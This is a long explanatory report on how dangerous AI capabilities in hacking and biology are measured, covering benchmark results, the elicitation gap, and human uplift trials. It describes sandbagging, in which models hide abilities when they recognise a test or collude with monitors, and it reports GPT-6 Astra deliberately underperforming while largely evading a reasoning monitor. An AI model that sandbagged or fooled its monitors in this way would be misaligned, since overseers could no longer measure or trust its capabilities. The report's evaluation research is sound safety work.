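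The FrontierCyber results don't follow Irregular's predicted order of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A model that solves a Hard challenge may therefore still fail at many that look easier to a person, so it is risky to assume that it can do everything below the highest level it has reached.

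The zero at the Elite level also rules out little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and scored no higher than 17.5% at any level. If each percentage is the share of challenges solved, the three lower levels must contain at least 195 challenges, which leaves at most 31 at the Elite level. Even if those 31 were a random sample of extremely well-protected systems, a model that could break into 9% of such systems would fail all of them about one time in 20.

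### Many runs, but few networks

Zero Energy shows that the Astra models can reliably complete a long attack with no planted route, but all 23 successes were on the same network. If a model either always succeeds or always fails on a given network, those successes count as one result. Even if AISI had chosen Zero Energy at random from all networks of its kind, one success would show with 95% confidence only that a model could take over at least 5% of them.

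That bound is very cautious, since the models' experiments and tool-building give some reason to expect success elsewhere. Showing how far the skill extends would still require tests on several quite different networks. A network that ran mostly on cloud services or had an industrial system attached would add more evidence than a second company network with the same defences.

FrontierCyber covers many more targets, and Astra found flaws in several kinds of product. Besides the database and browser flaws, it found one in an up-to-date phone that let an app change or delete text messages without permission. This is stronger evidence that the skill carries over to different targets. But Irregular reports success rates by difficulty rather than by type of target, so the published scores don't show whether Astra is much better at, say, databases than phones.

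There is much less evidence about defended networks. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team to investigate alerts or shut an attacker out, and The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also lacked active defenders. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* also reports that AI systems left warning signs when they faced defences. If GPT-6.2 Astra were equally noisy, a 15-hour run would give a security team plenty of time to notice something.

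RAND recommends tests with active defenders for this reason. Such tests might change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because evasion is the one skill on which GPT-6 Astra barely improved. Success on an unmonitored network is good evidence about the many organisations without a security team, but it doesn't show whether the attack would succeed against a team trying to stop it.

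## The elicitation gap

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could mean that it lacked the skill or that it had the skill and the test didn't bring it out, since the score is zero in both cases.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for example by improving its prompts and tools, allowing more attempts or training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's performance in a test and the best performance anyone could have got from it. In a failure to generalize, by contrast, the model lacks the skill a class of tasks requires, so drawing out the skills it already has won't help.

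### The same zero for different reasons

Suppose two models each fail all ten tasks in a class of reverse-engineering challenges. The test environment has no decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like source code. When the tester adds one, Model A solves eight of the ten tasks and Model B still solves none. Model A's elicitation gap in the first test was at least 80 percentage points. Model B may be unable to do this kind of work, or it may need something else the tester hasn't thought of.

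Testers can't measure the gap directly, because nobody observes a model's best possible performance. They can only discover that an earlier test underestimated the model when a later test gets a better result.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a puzzling result from a biology test that the company has since retired. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0.0%, so refusals probably weren't the cause.

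Exactly one of the five candidates was correct each time, though OpenAI didn't tell the models this. A model that picked one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time. If the test gave credit only for naming the correct protein and no others, ignorance alone can't explain Astra's zero. It may have chosen several candidates, or none. Some interim versions of the model worked out from a variable name in the test environment that there was only one answer, which could have raised their scores even if they were no better at biology.

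### InterCode-CTF, from 29% to 95%

The best-known example of an elicitation gap in hacking tests comes from InterCode-CTF, the set of 100 high-school challenges. Reported scores rose from 29% to 72% to 95% during 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported the 95% score and compared it with earlier results.

| Reported | Model | Setup | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
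| October 2023 | GPT-4 | InterCode's original scaffold | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind's own tests | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| September 2024 | Not named in the comparison | EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Simple scaffold, up to 30 turns, five attempts | 81 of 85 (95%) |

The rise reflects changes of model as well as better elicitation, and the set of tasks also changed. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed unavailable online resources. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%, and the last step would be a rise of about 11 points instead of 23.

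The results for GPT-4o alone are much better evidence of an elicitation gap, because the model and the 85 tasks stayed the same.

| Setup | Attempts per task | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Original design, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| New design, 30 turns, GPT-4o also does the planning | 5 | 79 |
| New design, 30 turns, o1-preview does the planning | 5 | 81 |

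The new design raised GPT-4o's total from 43 to 79 with half as many attempts. Using o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, to write the plans added only two more. When Turtayev and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini in the final setup but kept o1-preview for planning, the system still solved 71. On these challenges, the setup mattered more than which OpenAI model was used.

The changes were fairly simple. The original scaffold showed a model only its last five steps, cut each output to 500 characters and stopped after ten turns. Models often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new scaffold kept the whole history, installed common security tools and had the model write a thought before each command. It also used a feature that made the model give its commands and flags in the right format. When the researchers went back to the old way of reading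 commands, the model solved eight fewer tasks. Undoing any other single part of the setup that they tested reduced the total by three or four.

Memorisation may have inflated the scores. OpenAI's models sometimes submitted flags from unrelated challenges, which suggests that some of the benchmark was in their training data. Turtayev and colleagues asked their agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which they read as a sign that the tasks were simple. Even if the agent had memorised all nine, it would have solved 72 others. GPT-4o could also have submitted memorised flags in the original design, so memorisation doesn't easily explain why its score rose so much, although extra turns give a model more chances to remember something.

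Google DeepMind itself noticed that its agents often knew the right action but didn't rank it first, which is a sign of an elicitation gap. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Google DeepMind's low scores suggested that models had little ability to exploit flaws. Some researchers wrongly accepted that conclusion.

The differences between classes were also misleading. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 20 of 33 general-skills challenges but only 7 of 27 in reverse engineering and 4 of 19 in cryptography. A tester could easily have concluded that models generalized poorly to those two classes. The final 2024 setup solved 25 of 26 reverse engineering challenges and 14 of 15 in cryptography. Newer models probably account for some of this improvement, but it is unclear how much because the researchers don't break down GPT-4o's gains by category.

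GPT-4 also failed all four binary exploitation challenges. Three of them are among the 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues dropped, and their agent solved the fourth. If those three were already unsolvable in 2023, only one of GPT-4's four failures was on a solvable challenge.

### Better tools and unhelpful tips

The elicitation gap persisted after the models of 2024. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, a 2026 study, tested ten models from seven companies on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Replacing an ordinary Linux environment with Kali Linux and more than 100 security tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, which would be 19 more challenges on the full set.

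The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. This seven-point gap is smaller than the effect of the environment. If two laboratories had each tested one of the models, and only one laboratory had installed the tools, the ranking could have been reversed.

Some of the 9.5 points may come from the tools rather than the model. For example, a program that automatically cracks a common type of weak encryption could let a model solve a challenge without understanding the mathematics. This matters much less for estimating risk than for studying the model's knowledge, because attackers can install the same free tools.

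The researchers also gave the models tips for each category of challenge. In well-equipped environments, these tips often lowered scores, as did prompts that an AI system wrote automatically. If models did badly in some categories because nobody had told them the usual approach, we would expect the tips to help, so the result suggests that missing advice wasn't the main problem. It doesn't show that the models lacked the skill, because the tips could have repeated what they already knew or pushed them towards the wrong method. An overall result could also hide one category in which the tips worked well.

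Tools can affect some classes much more than others. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that trouble with decompilers held models back in reverse engineering and binary exploitation, the categories that rely most on decompilers. A tester with a poor environment could mistake this for a weakness in the models. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) concludes from a reading of several benchmarks that scaffolds raise scores in every category. The gains are largest in web challenges and smallest in cryptography that requires new mathematics. So the elicitation gap probably varies by class, and the cryptography failures look more like a missing skill than poor elicitation.

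When agents do poorly on a class of problems, evaluators can investigate by trying several very different setups. Bui and Rossi (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built agents of increasing complexity and ran them with several models on 30 web challenges from 14 classes of flaw. They also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that plans its own work. It solved 19 of the 30 challenges, about as many as the purpose-built agents, and all the agents struggled with the same classes.

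This makes it less likely that a quirk of one scaffold caused the failures. The pattern could reflect a missing skill or an obstacle shared by all the setups, such as a tool that none of them provided. With about two challenges per class, a few unusually hard ones could also make performance on a whole class look weak.

Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on 500 ordinary software repair tasks. Two agents that used the same model in different scaffolds agreed on 85% to 93% of tasks, and they agreed more often when the model was more capable. Agents that used different models in the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 88%.

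The same may not hold for hacking. Lee and colleagues ran three older models on NYU CTF Bench in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and the models scored between 1.7 and 5 points higher with EnIGMA. The ten-model study was built on D-CIPHER, so its scores may be somewhat low. Automatic coaching had a larger effect on some newer models in ExploitBench, and in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* AISI found no limit to the gains from a bigger token budget. Even if the scaffolds people have tried give similar results, they could all leave the same skill unused.

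### When elicitation can set an upper limit

By itself, elicitation gives only a lower bound, the best result so far. Companies need something closer to an upper bound if they want to call a model safe. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer would have to argue to get from one to the other. Redwood is an AI safety research organisation, and its account divides a capability evaluation into four steps:

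1. Choose a measure of the risk, such as the number of hidden flaws that a model inserts into a company's code.
2. Build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. In this example, the model tries to insert flaws into practice code while a monitor watches.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that result to a limit on the risk in real use.

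The argument can fail at any step. Even perfect elicitation in step 3 doesn't help if the proxy task leaves out the class of attack that matters, because the extrapolation in step 4 would be based on the wrong skill.

Redwood Research also separates two purposes of elicitation. One is "human-bounding" elicitation, in which testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. This gives the kind of practical upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart accept, as long as the testers can outdo those people. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try. A large team alone isn't enough, since participants in an earlier RAND study almost never solved its harder hacking challenges, even with AI tools.

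The same team couldn't try every method that the wider AI field might develop. If researchers publish a much better scaffold, the old limit no longer holds. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the developer keeps control of the model. If the weights are already public, the developer can't withdraw the model even if new tests reveal a danger.

"Generalization-bounding" elicitation accounts for the possibility that a model may do better in real use than in a test because something in the real situation unlocks a dangerous ability. Testers can't reproduce this effect simply by hiring skilled people. The model might deliberately hold back when it recognises a test, or it might have learnt to imitate how a person would do the task when its own methods would work better. The developer therefore has to test a version of the model that is at least as dangerous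 as the real one could turn out to be.

Training on dangerous tasks can help produce such a version. If a model avoids many kinds of harmful requests, training it to comply with some will probably make it comply with others, because the same habit leads it to avoid them all. Similarly, in Muzsai and colleagues' results, learning to run programs and use the output may have helped a model outside cryptography.

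But a model may underperform for a reason specific to one task. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model fails one of the test tasks, collusion, which means secretly cooperating with another AI system, such as a monitor that is supposed to report it. The model may be unable to collude, or it may be hiding that one ability because it is so useful, while doing its best on everything else. Good results on the five training tasks don't rule out hiding, because training on them never penalised the model for concealing its ability to collude.

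A random split has a 50% chance of putting collusion in the half the model doesn't train on. If the collection were very large, the split would almost certainly put some similar tasks in both halves, but developers don't have thousands of different dangerous tasks.

The developer could train the model on tasks very similar to collusion, but the model might then learn a new skill that the tester mistakes for a hidden one. Using less similar tasks reduces this risk but makes it more likely that a hidden skill goes undetected. Redwood's account gives no general formula for how similar the tasks should be, and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

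Selectively hiding a skill is also risky for the model. A sudden failure on one task looks suspicious if the model does well on similar tasks, while weak results on many tasks give training more chances to remove the behaviour. This protects testers much less when nobody knows roughly what score to expect.

Redwood's author doubted that the models of the time could sandbag in such a targeted way, but that is less reassuring now. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

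Training might also fail to reveal a skill for more ordinary reasons. Good examples of expert work are expensive, and a few may not be enough. Human examples may even be the wrong ones to imitate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so a model that learnt to work like a person might do worse.

Researchers can check an elicitation method by building a model that hides a skill they know it has, then seeing whether the method recovers it. Success is good evidence that the method works in similar cases. But a model built to underperform may differ from one that learnt to do so by itself. The check also can't show whether the method would find a skill that nobody has seen the model use.

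### Whether to train a model for the test

Developers and some of their critics disagree about how far elicitation should go. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should test versions of their models specially trained for each dangerous ability, because otherwise they underestimate the risk. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests recalled warning in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if training never became an important part of them.

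The case for training is strongest when attackers could do it themselves. Anyone who steals or legally downloads a model's weights can train the model for the exact task they want done. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym suggests that specialised training can also make a large difference, though some of that lead could come from fewer refusals.

The main objection is that a model might pass almost any test with enough training data. The score would then reflect the data more than the model the company plans to release. Users who can access a model only through a company's website also can't retrain it, so testing a specially trained version may overstate what they could do. Some of the essay's readers pointed out that scaffolds matter too, and that people keep inventing better ones after a model is released.

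A reasonable compromise is to match the training to the attacker's resources. A developer worried about theft of its model could give its testers the money, data and time that a capable thief might have, and report how much they used. If a small amount of training raises the score from zero to high, the developer should treat the skill as easy for an attacker to obtain, whether the training revealed it or taught it. If a high score requires a large specialised dataset, the danger is mostly limited to attackers who could build one.

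Recent system cards don't describe training models on the dangerous task itself. In the Astra card, OpenAI names scaffolding and prompting as its elicitation methods, and lists fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) among the methods that could bring out more capability. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the necessary level. It also used a helpful-only version for the same test in its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1. But making a model helpful-only doesn't give it practice at the dangerous task.

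Even refusals are hard to adjust for. OpenAI counts them as successes, which assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. This raised Astra's score on OpenAI's test of specialists' unwritten knowledge from 63% to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra about 86% on OpenAI's test.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of Astra directly. On two of the prediction tests, it scored 0.35 and 0.45, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the ordinary version. The thresholds were 0.60 and 0.75. Refusals therefore had little to do with Astra's low scores on those tests, but a version with practice at similar predictions might have come closer to the thresholds.

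## What uplift studies with human participants show

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. This is useful to measure because somebody who wants to misuse a model may lack professional testers' skill at getting good work out of it, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

### Comparison groups and ratios

In a typical study, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet but not AI, while the treatment group can use both. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. The outcome may be the share of people who finish, the quality of a written plan, the time taken or the number of steps completed.

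Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the tasks alone. If *H* is the performance of people without AI, *A* is the performance of the AI alone and *C* is the performance of people with AI, the study gives two ratios:

*U* = *C* / *H*

*S* = *C* / max(*H*, *A*)

*U* is the uplift. *S* is above 1 only if people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Suppose that people succeed 10% of the time, the AI succeeds 60% of the time, and people with AI succeed 40% of the time. *U* is then 40/10, or 4, and *S* is 40/60, or about 0.67. The AI helps these people a lot, but it succeeds more often when it works alone.

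A test of the model alone measures only *A*, which can overstate or understate uplift. A model may answer hard questions correctly and still give no uplift, because people could have found the answers online or because the hard part of the task is something else. It may also fail a task by itself but supply the one step that a person couldn't manage, so the uplift could be large.

The uplift ratio depends heavily on how often people succeed without AI. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of 4, though the second adds 20 times as many successes. If the control group already succeeds 40% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. Two studies may therefore report different ratios mainly because one study's tasks were harder for its control group.

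### Novices with hard biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on eight benchmarks, all done on a computer. (This is a different team from the one that built Cybench.) Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. The AI users could choose among several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

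With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. That is about a three-and-a-half-fold increase, while the headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Each question on this test required people to pick every correct statement from a list and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so the control group may have known very little.

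Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks for which the team had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets. The results might differ if both groups had the same time.

The models often did better alone. Zhang and colleagues give exact scores for both on four benchmarks.

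| Benchmark | Novices with AI | AI alone | Novices' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 25.3% | 49.2% | 24 points |
| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18 points |
| Work with human pathogens (HPCT) | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model | None (ahead by 17 and 7 points) |

The two large shortfalls seem to be measured against the best model on each test. The novices didn't know in advance which model that would be, so part of the gap comes from having to choose between models. Another part probably comes from novices overruling good answers. About 83% of the AI users tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave conflicting answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

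The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people improve on the models. The test had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% would be five correct answers, and the best model's score would be about four. A few participants also found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

AI didn't help on one benchmark, a long virology design task. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants didn't have to search for it, which AI might have made easier. The novices with AI still outscored the average model, partly because two of the four models refused most or all of the questions and each refusal counted as zero. Refusals matter less to people, who can switch to another model when one refuses.

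The study covers about 200 questions and four long tasks, which is a wide range of biology for an uplift study. But only ten people answered the questions from the six shorter benchmarks, and some participants had experience testing language models. The results are therefore better evidence about generalization across kinds of questions than across kinds of people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

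A plan or a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and AI (77). The trial lasted eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

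The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or technical help, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

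The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a large effect, and its result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have found a significant effect only about 36% of the time if AI had doubled the odds of success, and 73% of the time if it had tripled them.

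The other results mostly favour AI, but modestly. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harmful effect and a substantial benefit.

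On average, experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the three middle tasks. Both figures were much too high, so they had underestimated how hard the work was as well as overestimated how much AI would help.

### Missing skill or poor prompting

The two biology studies used models from about the same time, but their results are very different. If accuracy without AI was 5%, the computer study's confidence interval corresponds to an increase of 2.4 to 5.3 times. The laboratory estimate barely overlaps with that range. The participants and tasks also differed, so the contrast is only a rough guide to how results change when work moves from a computer to a laboratory.

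Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The participants may also have needed more than four hours of training. And some skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

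The first two explanations describe an elicitation gap. In the third, the benchmarks never covered a whole class of skill.

There is some evidence for an elicitation gap. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and without one a model can't comment on how the cells look. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence against an elicitation gap, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

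The idea that text conveys practical skills poorly also fits only part of the evidence. Experts thought that, of all the tasks, growing cells would depend most on skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded at it without one, and AI helped most clearly on this task.

The models had more trouble with DNA assembly, although much of its difficulty is in planning, and they often gave participants wrong information. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to order the right ones. LAB-Bench includes questions about this kind of planning, so the benchmarks at least partly covered the skill. Either the participants asked poor questions, or the models' skill didn't extend from benchmark questions to the problems participants had.

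Hand skills are a class that no written benchmark covers, but they can't explain the whole result. A trial with a third group, coached in prompting but not in biology, would separate the explanations better. If the coached group did much better than the other AI users, most of the shortfall would be an elicitation gap.

### Chatbots and agents against the same targets

In hacking, a model can do much more of the work itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran for AISI at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included both novices and people with technical skills, and half had access to AI. Participants attempted three complete attacks, each a chain of challenges.

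In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

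Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. In the computer-based biology study, by contrast, only about 10% of AI users showed any sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

RAND then tried the same challenges with the agent Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while people with chatbots had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they had to intervene only when a process got stuck.

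Both the models and the way people used them changed between these experiments. With a chatbot, a person has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report what happened. An agent does all of this itself. Separating the two effects would require testing all four combinations of model and method of use, and RAND tested only two.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Almost nobody completed the harder attacks | Not tested |
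| Models of 2026 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Other experiments suggest that both changes matter. On AISI's simulated company network, better models completed many more steps with the same token budget. On InterCode, a better scaffold nearly doubled the number of challenges that the same GPT-4o solved. But these tasks differed from RAND's, so the results don't show how much of RAND's improvement came from each change. If most of it came from the agent, chatbot trials underestimated what 2025 models could do for an attacker who set them up well. If most of it came from the models, the trial was accurate when RAND ran it and later went out of date.

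The new experiment also isn't an uplift study, because RAND's researchers ran the agent and no novices took part. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. This seems likely, given how little the researchers did, but some people may have trouble installing it or not know what to do when a process gets stuck.

When an agent can do the whole task, a test of the model alone becomes a much better guide to uplift, because a novice who can only type in a goal will succeed about as often as the agent does. This doesn't apply to laboratory work unless the model can also control the equipment.

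### When people improve on the agent

Skilled people may still add something to what an AI agent can do alone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) by experience. In each of the 20 pairs, one person could use Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Each tester had eight hours to find security problems in an identical copy of the same network. The agent also attempted the task alone.

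| | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| Testers without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone | 76 | 0 of 1 |

The uplift in the average score is about 2.5. The testers with AI scored slightly lower than the agent (*S* is about 0.87), but most of them reached the internal network, which the agent never did. The agent earned its points by finding 22 problems in the outer part of the network. An evaluator who used only the score would conclude that people add nothing, while one who cared about how far an attacker could get would conclude that they add something.

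However, the agent made only one attempt. Even if its true chance of getting inside were 65%, the same as the testers' rate with AI, it would have a 35% chance of failing that attempt. The testers do seem to have contributed. According to the logs, they intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next, and the largest share of interventions came after it had broken into something. A stronger model might need less of this help. For example, the Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network on their own, though they began with more access than AISI had intended.

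AI also made the testers less careful about staying within the agreed targets. Of the 20 with AI, 15 attacked or scanned something outside them, compared with two of those without AI. A criminal wouldn't care about such limits, but might care if the extra activity made the attack easier to detect.

The advantage of AI may shrink as people become more skilled. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is consistent with Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which a tester without AI got the highest individual score.

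### Earlier trials and Anthropic's 2.53

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) compares published uplift trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The early trials found little uplift. In 2024, RAND found no significant effect on biological attack plans by 15 teams, OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 among 100 people, and Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts.

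Anthropic's 2025 trial had a more worrying result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 1.70 times as high. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections after its evaluations failed to rule out a dangerous level of uplift.

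Groups this small give noisy results. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplifts of 2.1 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two Anthropic trials, both on planning tasks of this kind, and describe only the 2.1 as significant. The 2.53 figure also measures the quality of a plan and does not directly measure whether the person could carry it out. Anthropic separately ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

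Anthropic has since moved to harder tests, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one trial on writing virology protocols and another on catastrophic scenarios. The summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that in the first trial, people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. People with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, so either Opus 4.6 was less helpful for this task or the difference is noise.

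Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also ran their own trial, with 527 participants across the four types of weapon. Some wrote attack plans with an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts rated at least some of the model's instruction as good as an expert's for all four types. The share rated that highly was almost identical for chemical weapons (69%) and radiological ones (68%), but the researchers confirmed substantial uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, it retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the threshold.

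A tester who looked only at the quality of the model's instruction would have found the chemical and radiological results equally worrying. But the researchers considered uplift confirmed only if an improvement was statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, equaled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. A model that helped people only with new plans would not meet this standard, though it might still help an attacker.

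The table shows how many kinds of task the main studies cover. The ratios measure different things, so they aren't a ranking.

| Study | Participants | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, on Anthropic's trial | 8 to 10 per group | One planning task | Plans scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight benchmarks, all on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |
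| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Five laboratory tasks from one kind of project | No significant gain in completion |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Three attacks | Mostly no significant gain |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | One network | Scores 2.5 times as high |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | One scenario for each of four types of weapon | Substantial uplift for one type |

Adding participants makes a study's estimates more precise for the tasks it tested, but not for other tasks. Even with thousands of people, the Amazon trial would cover only one biological scenario. The laboratory trial's estimate for a "typical" task depends on its five tasks resembling the ones it left out. Results varied widely between tasks within these studies, which is a good reason to doubt that an uplift ratio from one kind of work applies to another.

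### The case for routine trials

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should routinely measure uplift and publish the results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Companies already promise to act if a model significantly helps people cause certain harms, but their benchmark scores don't measure that help. Red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous output from a model, often end once the model produces it. Aguirre and colleagues also want studies of people using AI to become a standard part of cyber evaluations.

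Uplift trials with human participants were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

The main objections to these studies are that they are expensive and slow. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial together spent more than 22,000 hours on it. The Amazon trial produced about 700 plans, each rated by at least four experts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could do the first round of grading, but someone would have to check that it didn't bias the grades.

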